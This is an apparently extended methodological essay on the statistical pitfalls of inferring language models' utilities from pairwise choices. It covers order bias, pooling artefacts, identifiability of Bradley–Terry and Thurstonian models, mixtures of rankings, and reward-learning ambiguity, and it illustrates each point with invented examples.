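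A single α assumes that order matters equally for every pair. Researchers could estimate a separate α for each pair, but that would use up one of the two percentages per pair. The letter A usually labels the option that comes first, so α also combines bias towards the letter with bias towards the position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* replaced the letters with randomly chosen tokens (the units of text that an AI model produces), and the results barely changed, which suggests that the bias comes from the position.

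That study also measured the lean directly, by offering AI models the same thing twice. The researchers paired each of 170 investment portfolios with itself and calculated

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

An AI model scores 1 if it gives both letters the same probability and 0 if it puts all the probability on one letter. The researchers read the first-token probabilities directly for models with open weights, and estimated them from repeated answers for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o at 0.009, averaged below 0.1, which means the favoured letter got more than 95% of the probability on average.

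The label can decide many choices even when the score is high. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, scored 0.84 and Gemma 2 9B, from Google, scored 0.80, which correspond to pushes towards one label of about 0.33 and 0.41 in log-odds. One more percentage point of expected return adds 0.039 to the log-odds for Llama and 0.249 for Gemma. With the risk term held fixed, the favoured label can outweigh about eight percentage points of return in Llama's choices and fewer than two in Gemma's. Researchers should therefore compare α with the gaps between the outcomes they study.

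The portfolio study's main tests removed the lean by combining the two orders, as in the example above. After this correction, every AI model tested preferred portfolios with a higher return and lower risk. This result is weak evidence of how a model will choose on any single prompt, because a model could pass the tests and still pick the worse portfolio whenever it came first.

The same remedy works for wording that favours one side. Tim, a researcher posting on the forum LessWrong, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 43,960 questions that make an AI model trade off two values, such as legal justice and experience sharing. Some questions nudge the model towards one value, so the fit included a term for the nudge. The fitted scores predicted only 63.9% of held-out results for GPT-4o, compared with the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report for one-letter answers. The comparison is rough, because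 each of the 3,302 values appeared in only about 27 questions and the fit used graded free text. Still, a good fit to one-letter answers may not carry over to other ways of collecting choices.

### Whether "always A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that an indifferent AI model, given a prompt that allows only "A" or "B", has no way to express indifference and so settles on one letter, whichever order the options appear in. As evidence, they cite GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car, where it answered "A" in both orders. GPT-4o picked the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they cut the amount to $1,000. They also found that, across a wide range of AI models, utilities fitted to pooled answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without pooling.

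A simpler explanation also fits both findings. The AI model may lean towards "A" on every question, but this bias would decide the answer only when the gap between the options is small. GPT-4o might then still slightly prefer the car to $3,000. Pooling would improve held-out accuracy in this case too, because it cancels the bias.

The two accounts differ in what should happen as the sum rises from $1,000 to $10,000. If "A" expresses indifference, the gap after correcting for order should stay at zero over a range of sums. If the AI model leans towards "A", the gap should change steadily and cross zero at a single sum. Ten sampled answers may not show the difference, since all ten can be "A" throughout the range, but token probabilities could. The portfolio study gives some support to the second account. A utility function linear in expected return and a measure of risk explained 89% to 98%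 of the variation in the corrected gaps of seven open-weight AI models. But these percentages cover pairs of all kinds, and an indifference zone among the closest pairs would hardly affect them.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Researchers can also give the AI model the option of expressing no preference. Khan and colleagues did this when they retested one of the best-known findings in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o about all 55 pairs of the same 11 countries, in both orders and on two scales. The first scale had four points, each favouring one of the two countries, and the second added a midpoint labelled "No preference".

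On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose the midpoint for every pair, so every country averaged 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice had produced much of the apparent hierarchy. They note that they averaged ratings, whereas the original study derived its figures from fitted utilities, so the sizes of the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

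The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o may be indifferent, or it may have a weak preference that shows only when it has to choose. It may also have learned in training to say that all lives count equally, whatever it would do in other settings. Researchers could test for indifference by improving one option slightly. Suppose a model answers "No preference" when asked to choose between saving 100 people in one country and 100 in another. If the two outcomes have equal utility, and saving more people is better, the model should prefer saving 101 people in either country to saving 100 in the other. If it still answers "No preference", researchers should not record the original answer as a tie between two utilities.

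### What a high correlation can hide

Mazeika and colleagues tested how far the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depend on the prompt. They varied:

- the language, among English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the phrasing of the question, for example "Which of these choices would you select?"
- the labels, such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y
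- the context, by placing the question after long records of software engineering work

They fitted utilities under each condition and found high correlations between the mean utilities throughout. Their baseline was a set of random utilities, which is easy to beat because random utilities have a correlation near zero with anything. A second run of the same prompt would show how high the correlation could get if the prompt made no difference.

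The correlation can stay high while many individual choices change. Suppose half of the 500 outcomes are clearly good and half clearly bad, with mean utilities around 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. A new wording randomly reorders the outcomes within each half but moves none between halves. The correlation between the old and new utilities would be 0.94, yet the AI model would reverse its preference in a quarter of all pairs. If the utilities instead follow a single bell curve in both conditions, a correlation of 0.95 still means a reversal in 10% of pairs, or about 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs.

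Two different sets of preferences can be very highly correlated. In the paper, when an AI model simulated American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98. Researchers who want to know whether a change of prompt matters should also report the share of pairs in which the majority answer changes, especially among outcomes with similar utilities.

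### How pooling can create a ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, analysed each condition separately and then pooled them all. They used one-sentence descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They showed an AI model two acts at a time and asked which was morally worse, and the model had to answer "1" or "2". The acts were in six groups of seven, from most to least severe, with 21 pairs in each group. Each pair was shown in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five AI models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

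The researchers read off the probabilities that the AI model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token rather than sampling answers, so the percentages contain no sampling error. They then ran three tests on each of the 60 sets.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the AI model follows at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, which it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
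| Some mixture of rankings | 13 |

Passing the 50% test in 36 sets is far better than chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of winners across 21 pairs form a ranking. GPT-5.2 passed it in 10 of its 12 sets and Llama 4 in only four.

The 13 passes on the mixture test make the choices look more chaotic than they are. Suppose an AI model picks the horse over the kayak 99% of the time, the kayak over the mug 99%, and the horse over the mug 95%. It has a clear ranking, but no mixture fits, because the triangle inequalities require the last figure to be at least 98%. Nobody would notice such a small violation in sampled answers, but it shows up in exact probabilities. In the fourth severity group, GPT-5.2 ranked the principles the same way in both orders and followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, yet it passed the mixture test in one order and failed it in the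 other.

The order of the options had a large effect. The researchers compared the two orders in 30 cases, one for each combination of AI model and severity group. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of violations. Some changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping fifth and sixth place in the most severe group, but in Grok's fourth group physical care fell from first place to sixth, and Llama 4's ranking in the fifth group almost exactly reversed. Of the four unchanged cases, two had a ranking, both from GPT-5.2, and the other two had the same cycle in both orders.

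A pure order effect can produce a reversed ranking. Suppose researchers list the seven principles in a fixed sequence and, in each pair, always show the earlier one first. An AI model that always answers "1" then appears to rank the principles in that sequence, and in the reverse sequence when the researchers swap the options. It would pass all three tests both times. If the researchers randomized which principle came first in each pair, the same model's choices would almost certainly contain cycles.

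Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 percentages for each pair of principles. Four of the five AI models now passed both the 50% test and the mixture test, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging although none of its 12 separate sets had done so. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Horse over kayak | Kayak over mug | Horse over mug |
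|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak and mug described in one wording | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Kayak and mug described in another wording | 20% | 20% | 95% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 57.5% |

Under each wording, the AI model's choices form a cycle too strong for any mixture of rankings to produce. The cycles run in opposite directions, so averaging the choices gives a mild but consistent preference for the horse, then the kayak, then the mug. If the choices under each wording did fit a mixture of rankings, their average would fit one too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

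The pooled ranking may still reflect something real, since physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that formed a ranking. In the detailed results, GPT-5.2 gave exactly its pooled ranking in the fourth group, in both orders, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the pooled structure matched no individual set. The claim holds for the other three AI models. Human raters judged the violations of physical care worse than those of loyalty in every group, so the pooled ranking may reflect the severity of the acts more than the principles behind them.

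Wasson and colleagues pooled choices across both severity and order. An AI model is inconsistent if it changes its ranking when the same two acts swap places, but not if it ranks seven serious acts one way and seven minor acts another, because those acts are different. Mazeika and colleagues pool only the two orders of the same pair, and the combined average from Wasson and colleagues cannot show how much of the effect would remain with pooling across order alone.

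The study is also limited to answers without reasoning, because the researchers could not extract comparable probabilities after reasoning. They point to earlier work in which AI models reached different conclusions when they could elaborate first. They also could not include Anthropic's Claude models, which do not reveal token probabilities. Using only the first token is also risky because an AI model may give much of its probability to other words. In this study, "1" and "2" together received at least 98% of the probability on average, but in the portfolio study Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on something other than the permitted letters.

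### Which pairs to ask about

In a Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the utility gap between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking one of them. An answer about an evenly matched pair therefore gives about 25 times as much information as one about a pair that the AI model decides the same way 99% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues use this idea to choose their pairs. They first ask about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the Thurstonian model to the answers. Then they look for new pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted means and have appeared in few comparisons so far. They ask about a batch of these, refit the model and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they relax the criteria and, as a last resort, add random pairs. They report that this gives higher accuracy than random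 selection for the same number of questions.

The procedure changes what a measure of fit means. Suppose a utility model predicts 75% of close pairs correctly and 98% of the rest. If 80% of the collected pairs are close, its accuracy on them is 80%. On a random sample in which only 20% are close, the same utility model's accuracy is 93%. The random held-out pairs that Mazeika and colleagues use include many easy comparisons, which raise the accuracy. Reporting accuracy by the size of the utility gap would be more informative than either average.

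The order of the options is also most likely to decide the answer in close pairs, so order effects may be rare across all 124,750 pairs but common in the data that determine the utilities. Early mistakes can also persist. If the first fit wrongly puts the horse far above the kayak, the procedure is unlikely to select that pair, and only comparisons with other outcomes can correct the error. Including some randomly chosen pairs in every batch guards against this.

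Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional final step that adds what they call pseudolabels. For pairs that researchers never asked about, they take the utility model's own prediction as the answer if it is confident enough, then fit the utility model once more. This adds no information about the AI model, because every pseudolabel follows from answers the researchers already had. If they record a 96% prediction as a certain win, the new fit will also tend to exaggerate the gap in utility between the two options.

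Pseudolabels can make the fit look much better than it is. Suppose the fitted utilities match the AI model's choices on 90% of the 8,965 pairs it answered, and the researchers then add 60,000 pseudolabels. The utilities match nearly all of these by construction, so agreement across the whole dataset rises to about 99%, even though the AI model has answered no more questions. Researchers who use pseudolabels should therefore calculate accuracy only on pairs the AI model has answered.

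## Which parameters the comparisons can determine

The fitting software returns a number for every parameter, including those the answers don't determine. The numbers for these undetermined parameters depend on where the search started, when it stopped and what the researchers assumed in advance. In a table of results, they look like the numbers that the answers did determine.

### Shift and scale

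Adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes no prediction, so researchers have to choose the level. They usually set one reference outcome to zero or make all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. They also warn that a badly chosen reference outcome adds its uncertainty to all the other estimated scores.

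Suppose an AI model compares a horse with a kayak 100 times and the kayak with a mug only 10 times, and splits its answers about evenly for both pairs. If the mug's score is fixed at zero, the standard errors are 0.66 for the horse and 0.63 for the kayak. If the scores are instead constrained to sum to zero, the standard errors are 0.25 for the horse, 0.22 for the kayak and 0.43 for the mug. The gap between the horse and the kayak has a standard error of 0.20 under both conventions, so it is safer to report errors for gaps than for single scores.

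The comparisons also cannot determine the scale of a Thurstonian model with separate variances, because doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance changes no prediction. Researchers therefore need a second convention, such as giving the means a standard deviation of 1 across the outcomes.

These conventions matter most when researchers compare AI models with each other. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities become more alike as AI models grow, and one of their measures is cosine similarity, which depends on the level of the utilities. Suppose one AI model has utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for the horse, kayak and mug, and another has −1, 0 and 1. Their rankings are opposite, and their cosine similarity is −1. Adding 10 to all six utilities changes the cosine similarity to 0.99, although neither AI model's choices would change. The Pearson correlation stays at −1, and cosine similarity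 equals the Pearson correlation if each AI model's utilities average zero. Their other measure, the standard deviation of an outcome's utility across similar AI models, also requires a common scale.

No convention can guarantee that a gap of 1 means the same strength of preference in two AI models. Bradley–Terry scores are measured relative to the randomness in the answers, which researchers partly control through the sampling temperature. If only the two answer letters matter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between them, so a 70% preference becomes 84% and the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.69. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures, but the correlations would be just as high if every gap had doubled. Setting the standard deviation of the scores to 1 for every AI model removes the effect of temperature,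 but also removes any real difference in how firmly the models hold their preferences.

### Groups of outcomes without a common scale

If an AI model compares gifts only with gifts and policies only with policies, adding 5 to every gift's score changes none of the predictions for those comparisons. The data therefore cannot show whether the model prefers a kayak to a carbon tax. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) calls the probability of such a preference "arbitrary", because any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the best fit.

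Fitting software can hide this. Gradient ascent, a common method, repeatedly adjusts the scores slightly to improve the fit. In a Bradley–Terry model, the adjustments within each unlinked group sum to zero. If every score starts at zero, both groups still average zero at the end, and the average gift appears to be worth exactly as much as the average policy. Starting every gift at 5 instead would fit the data equally well but put the average gift 5 points above the average policy.

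Researchers can fix this by asking questions that compare options across the groups. For Bradley–Terry scores, a single pair, such as the kayak and the carbon tax, is enough to link the groups. But twenty answers that split about evenly give the gap between those two scores a standard error of 0.45, and this error carries over to every other comparison between a gift and a policy. With separate Thurstonian variances, each group has its own scale as well as its own level, so researchers need at least two crossing pairs.

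The random first batch of pairs in *Utility Engineering* almost certainly links all 500 outcomes, provided that each appears in three or more pairs. Missing links are more likely when researchers combine separate lists. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to 150 US policies, which can be compared with the utilities of the 500 general outcomes only if the AI model answered questions that linked the two lists.

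Even when comparisons link all the outcomes, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957: however one divides the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group must have beaten an outcome in the other. Wu and colleagues restate this condition as a chain of wins from every outcome to every other. They show that it is necessary and sufficient for the best-fitting scores to be finite and unique once researchers have fixed the level.

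Researchers can check Ford's condition only after seeing the answers. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes earlier proofs that the condition will probably hold if there are enough comparisons and the true scores are not too far apart. The scores are often too far apart in lists of outcomes for AI models, because the lists range from gifts of money to an asteroid impact.

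### Unanimous answers

Suppose the AI model picks the horse over the kayak in all ten samples, and again in all ten when the researchers swap the order. With a utility gap of 5, the probability of all twenty answers is 87%, and with a gap of 10 it is 99.9%. Increasing the gap always improves the fit, though by less and less, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The gap in the results is finite only because something other than the answers limited it.

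Often this is a prior, which makes scores far from zero less probable in advance. Let the horse beat both the kayak and the mug 20 times out of 20, while the kayak beats the mug 14 times out of 20. Fit a Bradley–Terry model in which each score has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The software then maximises

log-likelihood − (s(horse)² + s(kayak)² + s(mug)²) / (2τ²)

A small τ pulls the scores strongly towards zero, and a large τ barely affects any score that the answers determine well. The results for two values are:

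| | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between horse and kayak | 2.65 | 6.44 |
| Gap between kayak and mug | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| First gap divided by the second | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Predicted share for horse over kayak | 93% | 99.8% |

Both fits rank the three outcomes the same way and would have the same accuracy on held-out choices. But the utility gap between kayak and horse is about four times the gap between mug and kayak in the τ = 1 fit, and nearly eight times in the τ = 10 fit.

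Clipping has a similar effect. For a single unanimous pair, replacing 100% with 99% before fitting gives a gap of 4.60, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.91. Adding half an answer to each side, a common correction, gives 3.71. With no prior and no clipping, the gap depends on when fitting stops. Under gradient ascent with a fixed step size, it eventually grows by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of steps.

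According to Butler and Whelan, infinite or zero estimates are usually why a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit. They recommend finding the affected pairs before fitting, which can be done by drawing an arrow from each outcome to every outcome it has beaten at least once. If paths lead both ways between the horse and the kayak, the predicted probability that the horse wins is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from the horse to the kayak, the probability is 1, and if no path leads either way, it is arbitrary. An order term complicates the check because, if the horse wins only when listed first, its position may be the reason. Butler and Whelan therefore treat "horse listed first" and "horse listed second" as separate entries and add rules that keep the two consistent.

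For a pair with an infinite gap, researchers can still report a lower bound. Twenty unanimous answers would be less than 5% likely if the true probability were below 86%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.8. The answers therefore support a gap of at least 1.8 but set no upper limit.

They can also add outcomes in between. If the horse beats a bicycle 16 times out of 20 and the bicycle beats the kayak 17 times out of 20, a chain of wins runs from the horse to the kayak and another runs back. The best-fitting gap between horse and kayak is then finite, about 3.55, even with the twenty unanimous answers included. Mazeika and colleagues favour pairs with similar fitted means, which helps because these pairs are the most likely to produce mixed answers. But the 3.55 depends on the logistic curve, because the horse was never observed losing to the kayak.

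A Thurstonian model has a similar problem. Its predictions depend on the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so the software can push a predicted probability towards 100% by moving the means apart or by shrinking the variances towards zero. A tiny fitted variance may therefore result from a run of unanimous answers, and is weak evidence of how steady the AI model's preference is.

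### A separate variance for each outcome

With N outcomes, a Thurstonian model with separate variances has N means and N variances. The level and scale are arbitrary, which leaves 2N − 2 free parameters. Comparing every pair gives N(N − 1)/2 percentages.

| Outcomes | Free parameters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

With three outcomes, there are too few percentages to determine both the means and the variances, however many answers each percentage is based on. Suppose the AI model picks the horse over the kayak 76% of the time, the kayak over the mug 76%, and the horse over the mug 92%. Means of 2, 1 and 0 with all variances equal to 1 fit exactly, which makes the gap between horse and kayak equal to the gap between kayak and mug. Variances of 1.62 for the horse, 1 for the kayak and 0.25 for the mug also fit exactly, but with gaps of 1.15 and 0.79. Exchanging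 the variances of the horse and the mug reverses the two gaps and still fits exactly, so the percentages cannot show which gap is larger.

With four outcomes the counts are equal, so a close fit gives little reason to believe the utility model, although some patterns still cannot fit. Five outcomes leave two percentages to spare. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* have 998 free parameters and 8,965 pairs, which looks ample. But having enough percentages is only a necessary condition, and very different parameters can give almost the same predictions:

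| Outcome | Mean and variance, version 1 | Mean and variance, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | −1.5 and 1 | −1.275 and 0.49 |
| Kayak | −0.5 and 1 | −0.475 and 0.81 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 and 1 | 0.525 and 1.21 |
| Horse | 1.5 and 1 | 1.725 and 1.69 |

In version 1 the outcomes are equally spaced. In version 2 the step from bicycle to horse is one and a half times the step from mug to kayak, and the horse's variance is more than three times the mug's. Yet the two versions differ by at most about half a percentage point on each of the six pairs. In version 2 the better outcomes are further apart but also more variable, and the two changes nearly cancel.

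Adding more outcomes does not solve this. Version 2 replaces each mean μ with μ + 0.1μ² and each standard deviation with 1 + 0.2μ, and any further outcomes between the mug and the horse could follow the same rule with equally small differences. Researchers would need more than ten thousand answers to detect a difference of half a percentage point on a single pair near 92%. Combining thousands of pairs provides more evidence, but errors in the assumed shape of the randomness also accumulate. Replacing the normal curve with a suitably scaled logistic one changes predictions by up to nearly one percentage point.

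The choice of pairs also affects how well the variances can be estimated. If two outcomes have the same mean, the utility model predicts 50% whatever their variances are, so comparing them gives no information about the variances. An adaptive procedure that favours pairs with similar means therefore provides a lot of information about the means and little about the variances. To check whether a conclusion depends on the fitted variances, researchers can refit the model with every variance fixed at 1.

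Psychologists have studied these problems for decades. Thurstone's Case III model treats utilities as independent and allows each its own variance, and his Case V adds the assumption that the variances are equal. In *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, Tsai (2000) says it is well known that neither model has a unique representation for paired comparisons, and groups the possible representations into equivalence classes whose members fit the data equally well. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extends this to studies in which each person judges every pair.

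Much of the non-uniqueness concerns correlations between utilities. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone’s Unrestricted Model*, study a model that allows any correlations and adds some random error to each pair. Citing Tsai's 2003 paper, they state that a model with n outcomes needs n + 2 constraints. They then show how to convert one solution with variances of 1 into others that fit equally well. Choose a positive number c, multiply every mean by √c and every pair's error variance by c, and replace each correlation r with

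c × r + (1 − c)

as long as the results still form a valid set of correlations. With c = 0.5, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.5. So one researcher could report that an AI model's utilities for the horse and the kayak vary independently, another could report that they rise and fall together, and no comparison would favour either. The reason is that anything that raises all utilities at once cancels when the AI model compares two of them.

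These psychological studies also give researchers more information than most AI experiments do. When one person judges every pair, researchers can see which answers go together. When an AI model receives each question in a fresh conversation, they get only a percentage for each pair. A statistical model with unrestricted correlations and an error variance for each pair has N² − 2 free parameters, so with three outcomes it has seven parameters to fit to three percentages. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by assuming that utilities vary independently and that pairs have no errors of their own, but they cannot confirm these assumptions from the percentages alone.

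### Different mixtures with the same percentages

A mixture of rankings has even more freedom. Three outcomes have six possible rankings, so a mixture has five free weights to match three percentages. With five outcomes, it has 119 free weights to match ten percentages.

Suppose one AI model ranks three options horse, kayak, mug half the time and mug, kayak, horse the other half. A second model does the same with the rankings kayak, horse, mug and mug, horse, kayak. Both models choose each option half the time in every pair, as does a model that flips a coin. But the first model always ranks the kayak in the middle, while the second always ranks it first or last. A researcher could describe the same data as a conflict between two firm sets of values or as complete indifference.

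Some percentages determine the mixture. If the horse beats the kayak, the kayak beats the mug and the mug beats the horse, each exactly two times out of three, the only mixture that fits gives equal weight to the three rankings that each agree with two of those results. But this pattern is at the limit of what mixtures can produce. Most percentages that a mixture can fit are inside the limits, and many different mixtures fit them.

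Asking for a favourite among all three outcomes would separate the two AI models above, because the first never picks the kayak and the second picks it half the time. With four outcomes even this can fail. In 1998 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave an example of two different mixtures that agree on every possible set of options. Take the horse, kayak, mug and pen, and give each ranking a weight of one half:

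- **Mixture 1:** horse, kayak, mug, pen; and kayak, horse, pen, mug
- **Mixture 2:** horse, kayak, pen, mug; and kayak, horse, mug, pen

If the options include the horse or the kayak, the choice depends only on the order of those two, and the mixtures agree. If the only options are the mug and the pen, each is chosen half the time in both mixtures. The mixtures differ in whether a preference for the horse over the kayak goes with a preference for the mug over the pen, and single choices never show this. In 2022 the economist Christopher Turansick worked out exactly when choices from every set of options do determine the weights.

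Researchers could ask the AI model to rank all four outcomes in one answer, or to compare several pairs in one conversation. Either method would show which preferences go together, if the model keeps to one ranking throughout. Earlier answers may also influence later ones, so the mixture of rankings found this way may differ from the one behind separate answers.

Researchers can also restrict the mixture. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives each component its own Bradley–Terry scores, with a prior under which they sum to zero, and a separate rate of random answers. It calls the resulting utility model "liable to be unidentifiable" and tests on synthetic data whether the fitting procedure recovers known components. Such restrictions can select one mixture from the many that fit, but the selection then depends partly on the assumed form. Even in the best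 case, the numbering of the components is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two fits have to match components by content.

### Checking what the fit can recover

Researchers can find most of these failures by simulation before they interpret any fitted number. They invent an AI model whose utilities they know, generate its answers, and see whether the fit returns those utilities. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández recommend simulating each particular application, because good results for one set of true values do not guarantee good results for another. For utilities fitted to an AI model's choices, the procedure could be:

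1. Choose several sets of true parameters, including some with very large gaps, some with unequal variances, and some with groups of outcomes at different levels.
2. Generate the same number of answers per pair as in the real study. If the real study chose its pairs adaptively, run the adaptive procedure on the simulated answers too.
3. Refit the utility model with the same software and settings, put the true and fitted values on the same level and scale, and compare them.
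4. Refit the real data from several starting points, with stronger and weaker priors, and with more optimisation steps.
5. Report only the results that hold up in both the simulations and the refits. Give ranges or lower bounds for the rest.

The true values in step 1 should differ from those the prior favours. With a prior centred on zero, the fit will place both the unlinked gifts and the unlinked policies around zero. If the simulated groups also average zero, the recovery will look perfect. If the researchers instead set the gifts' true values 5 points above those of the policies, the fit will clearly miss the gap.

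Varying only the starting point is not enough either, because a normal prior on Bradley–Terry scores gives the fit a single best answer even where the data don't determine one. Every starting point then leads to the same answer. In the example with unanimous answers, τ = 1 always gives a gap of 2.65 between the horse and the kayak, and only changing the prior shows that the data don't determine this number. The researchers could still report the ranking after that change, along with a gap of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between the kayak and the mug and a gap of at least 1.8 between the horse and the kayak.

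Simulated answers should sometimes come from a process that the utility model does not assume. Nobody knows the process by which an AI model chooses, so a method that recovers the truth only when its own assumptions hold offers little reassurance. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used two processes to simulate choices for a method that learns the strength of people's preferences from their response times. One was a Bradley–Terry process, and the other was a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice.

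Kaufmann and colleagues also measure how well a fit recovers the sizes of utility gaps, separately from how well it recovers rankings. Across pairs of options, they correlate the absolute gap in true utility with the absolute gap in fitted utility. Shifting or rescaling the utilities does not affect this measure, and a fit that orders every pair correctly can still score badly on it. A high score does not guarantee that each gap is accurate, however. For the two fits with different priors above, the correlation across the three gaps is 0.99, but the ratio of the first two gaps is twice as large in one fit as in the other. Researchers who plan to report a particular ratio should therefore check in the simulations whether the fit recovers it.

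## Separating utility from beliefs and from the choice rule

When an AI model picks an action with uncertain results, its choice depends on its utilities, its beliefs about what will happen, and the choice rule that turns these into an action. Researchers see only the action, so to work out the utilities they have to know or assume the beliefs and the choice rule.

### One decision, many explanations

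Suppose an AI model decides to treat a patient who may have a disease. If it minimises expected cost, it treats the patient when

p × c(missed case) > (1 − p) × c(false alarm)

where p is the probability of disease that it believes and c is the cost it assigns to each error. Rearranged, a missed case must cost more than (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm. If the AI model believes that p is 0.3, treating implies a ratio above 2.33. If it believes that p is 0.6, treating implies only a ratio above 0.67, so it might even consider a false alarm the worse error.

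The conclusion also depends on the choice rule. An AI model that judges each option by its worst possible result will treat the patient whenever a missed case is worse than a false alarm, whatever it believes about the patient.

More patients do not settle the matter. The inequality above is the same as

(odds of disease) × (cost ratio) > 1

so multiplying all the odds by some number and dividing the cost ratio by the same number changes no decision. Suppose the AI model starts treating when the true probability of disease reaches 30%. If its beliefs are accurate, the cost ratio is 2.33. If it overestimates the odds by a factor of 3.5, it believes 60% when the truth is 30%, and the cost ratio is 0.67. Both descriptions give the same decision for every patient.

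Beliefs affect fitted utilities even when the options look certain. An AI model might rank a carbon tax highly because it gives great weight to lower emissions, or because it expects the tax to lower them a lot. Two AI models that weigh emissions equally but expect different effects from the tax would get different utilities for it.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, from the agent's behaviour. The value of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation.

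In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the agent acts optimally. Even then, many reward functions fit the same policy, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy.

Suppose an AI agent can spend each hour coding or writing, and always codes. This is optimal whenever the reward for coding is at least as high as the reward for writing, so many reward functions fit. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggest heuristics that favour the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives coding a reward of 1 and writing a reward of −1, whether the agent's preference is strong or slight. The size of this gap comes from the limits the researchers set, and only its direction comes from the agent's behaviour.

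### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. It assumes that researchers have unlimited data and know both how the environment works and what the choice rule is.

One such change, potential shaping, moves reward between steps. It gives each situation a number Φ, which is zero once the task is over, and sets

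new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose an agent gets 10 for delivering a parcel and nothing for picking it up, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 while the agent holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. The agent now gets 4.5 for the pick-up and 5 for the delivery, and loses 0.5 for each step of delay in between. A prompt delivery is worth 9 under both reward functions, since 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 + 0.9 × 5. Every other sequence of events from the start also has the same value under both functions. A researcher who recovered the new function might report that the agent values picking up parcels for its own sake.

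Another change moves reward between the possible results of a single action. If a treatment works half the time, rewards of 10 for a cure and 0 for a failure give the same expected reward as 4 for a cure and 6 for a failure, so the agent's choices would not show whether it prefers a cure.

How much of this freedom remains depends on the data:

| Data | What stays open, apart from rewards for events that never arise |
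|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choice probabilities in every situation | Moving reward between steps, and between the results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Moving reward between steps, if every starting situation has the same Φ |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over whole courses of events | The same, and also the scale |
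| Noisy comparisons of any stretch of events, including single steps | Nothing |

In the noisy rows, the choice rule is logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a known amount of noise. Noisy comparisons can then reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two values are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the AI model's mistakes follow another pattern, the fitted gaps between values will be wrong.

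The last row is also hard to achieve with a language model. Researchers would have to ask the model about picking up a parcel and exclude everything that happens afterwards, but its answer may still reflect the assumption that a delivery follows.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same choices, researchers who only want to predict those choices do not need to know which function is right. Skalse and colleagues formalise this and find that, in a fixed environment, most of the kinds of data they consider are enough to work out an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine which gambles are worth taking.

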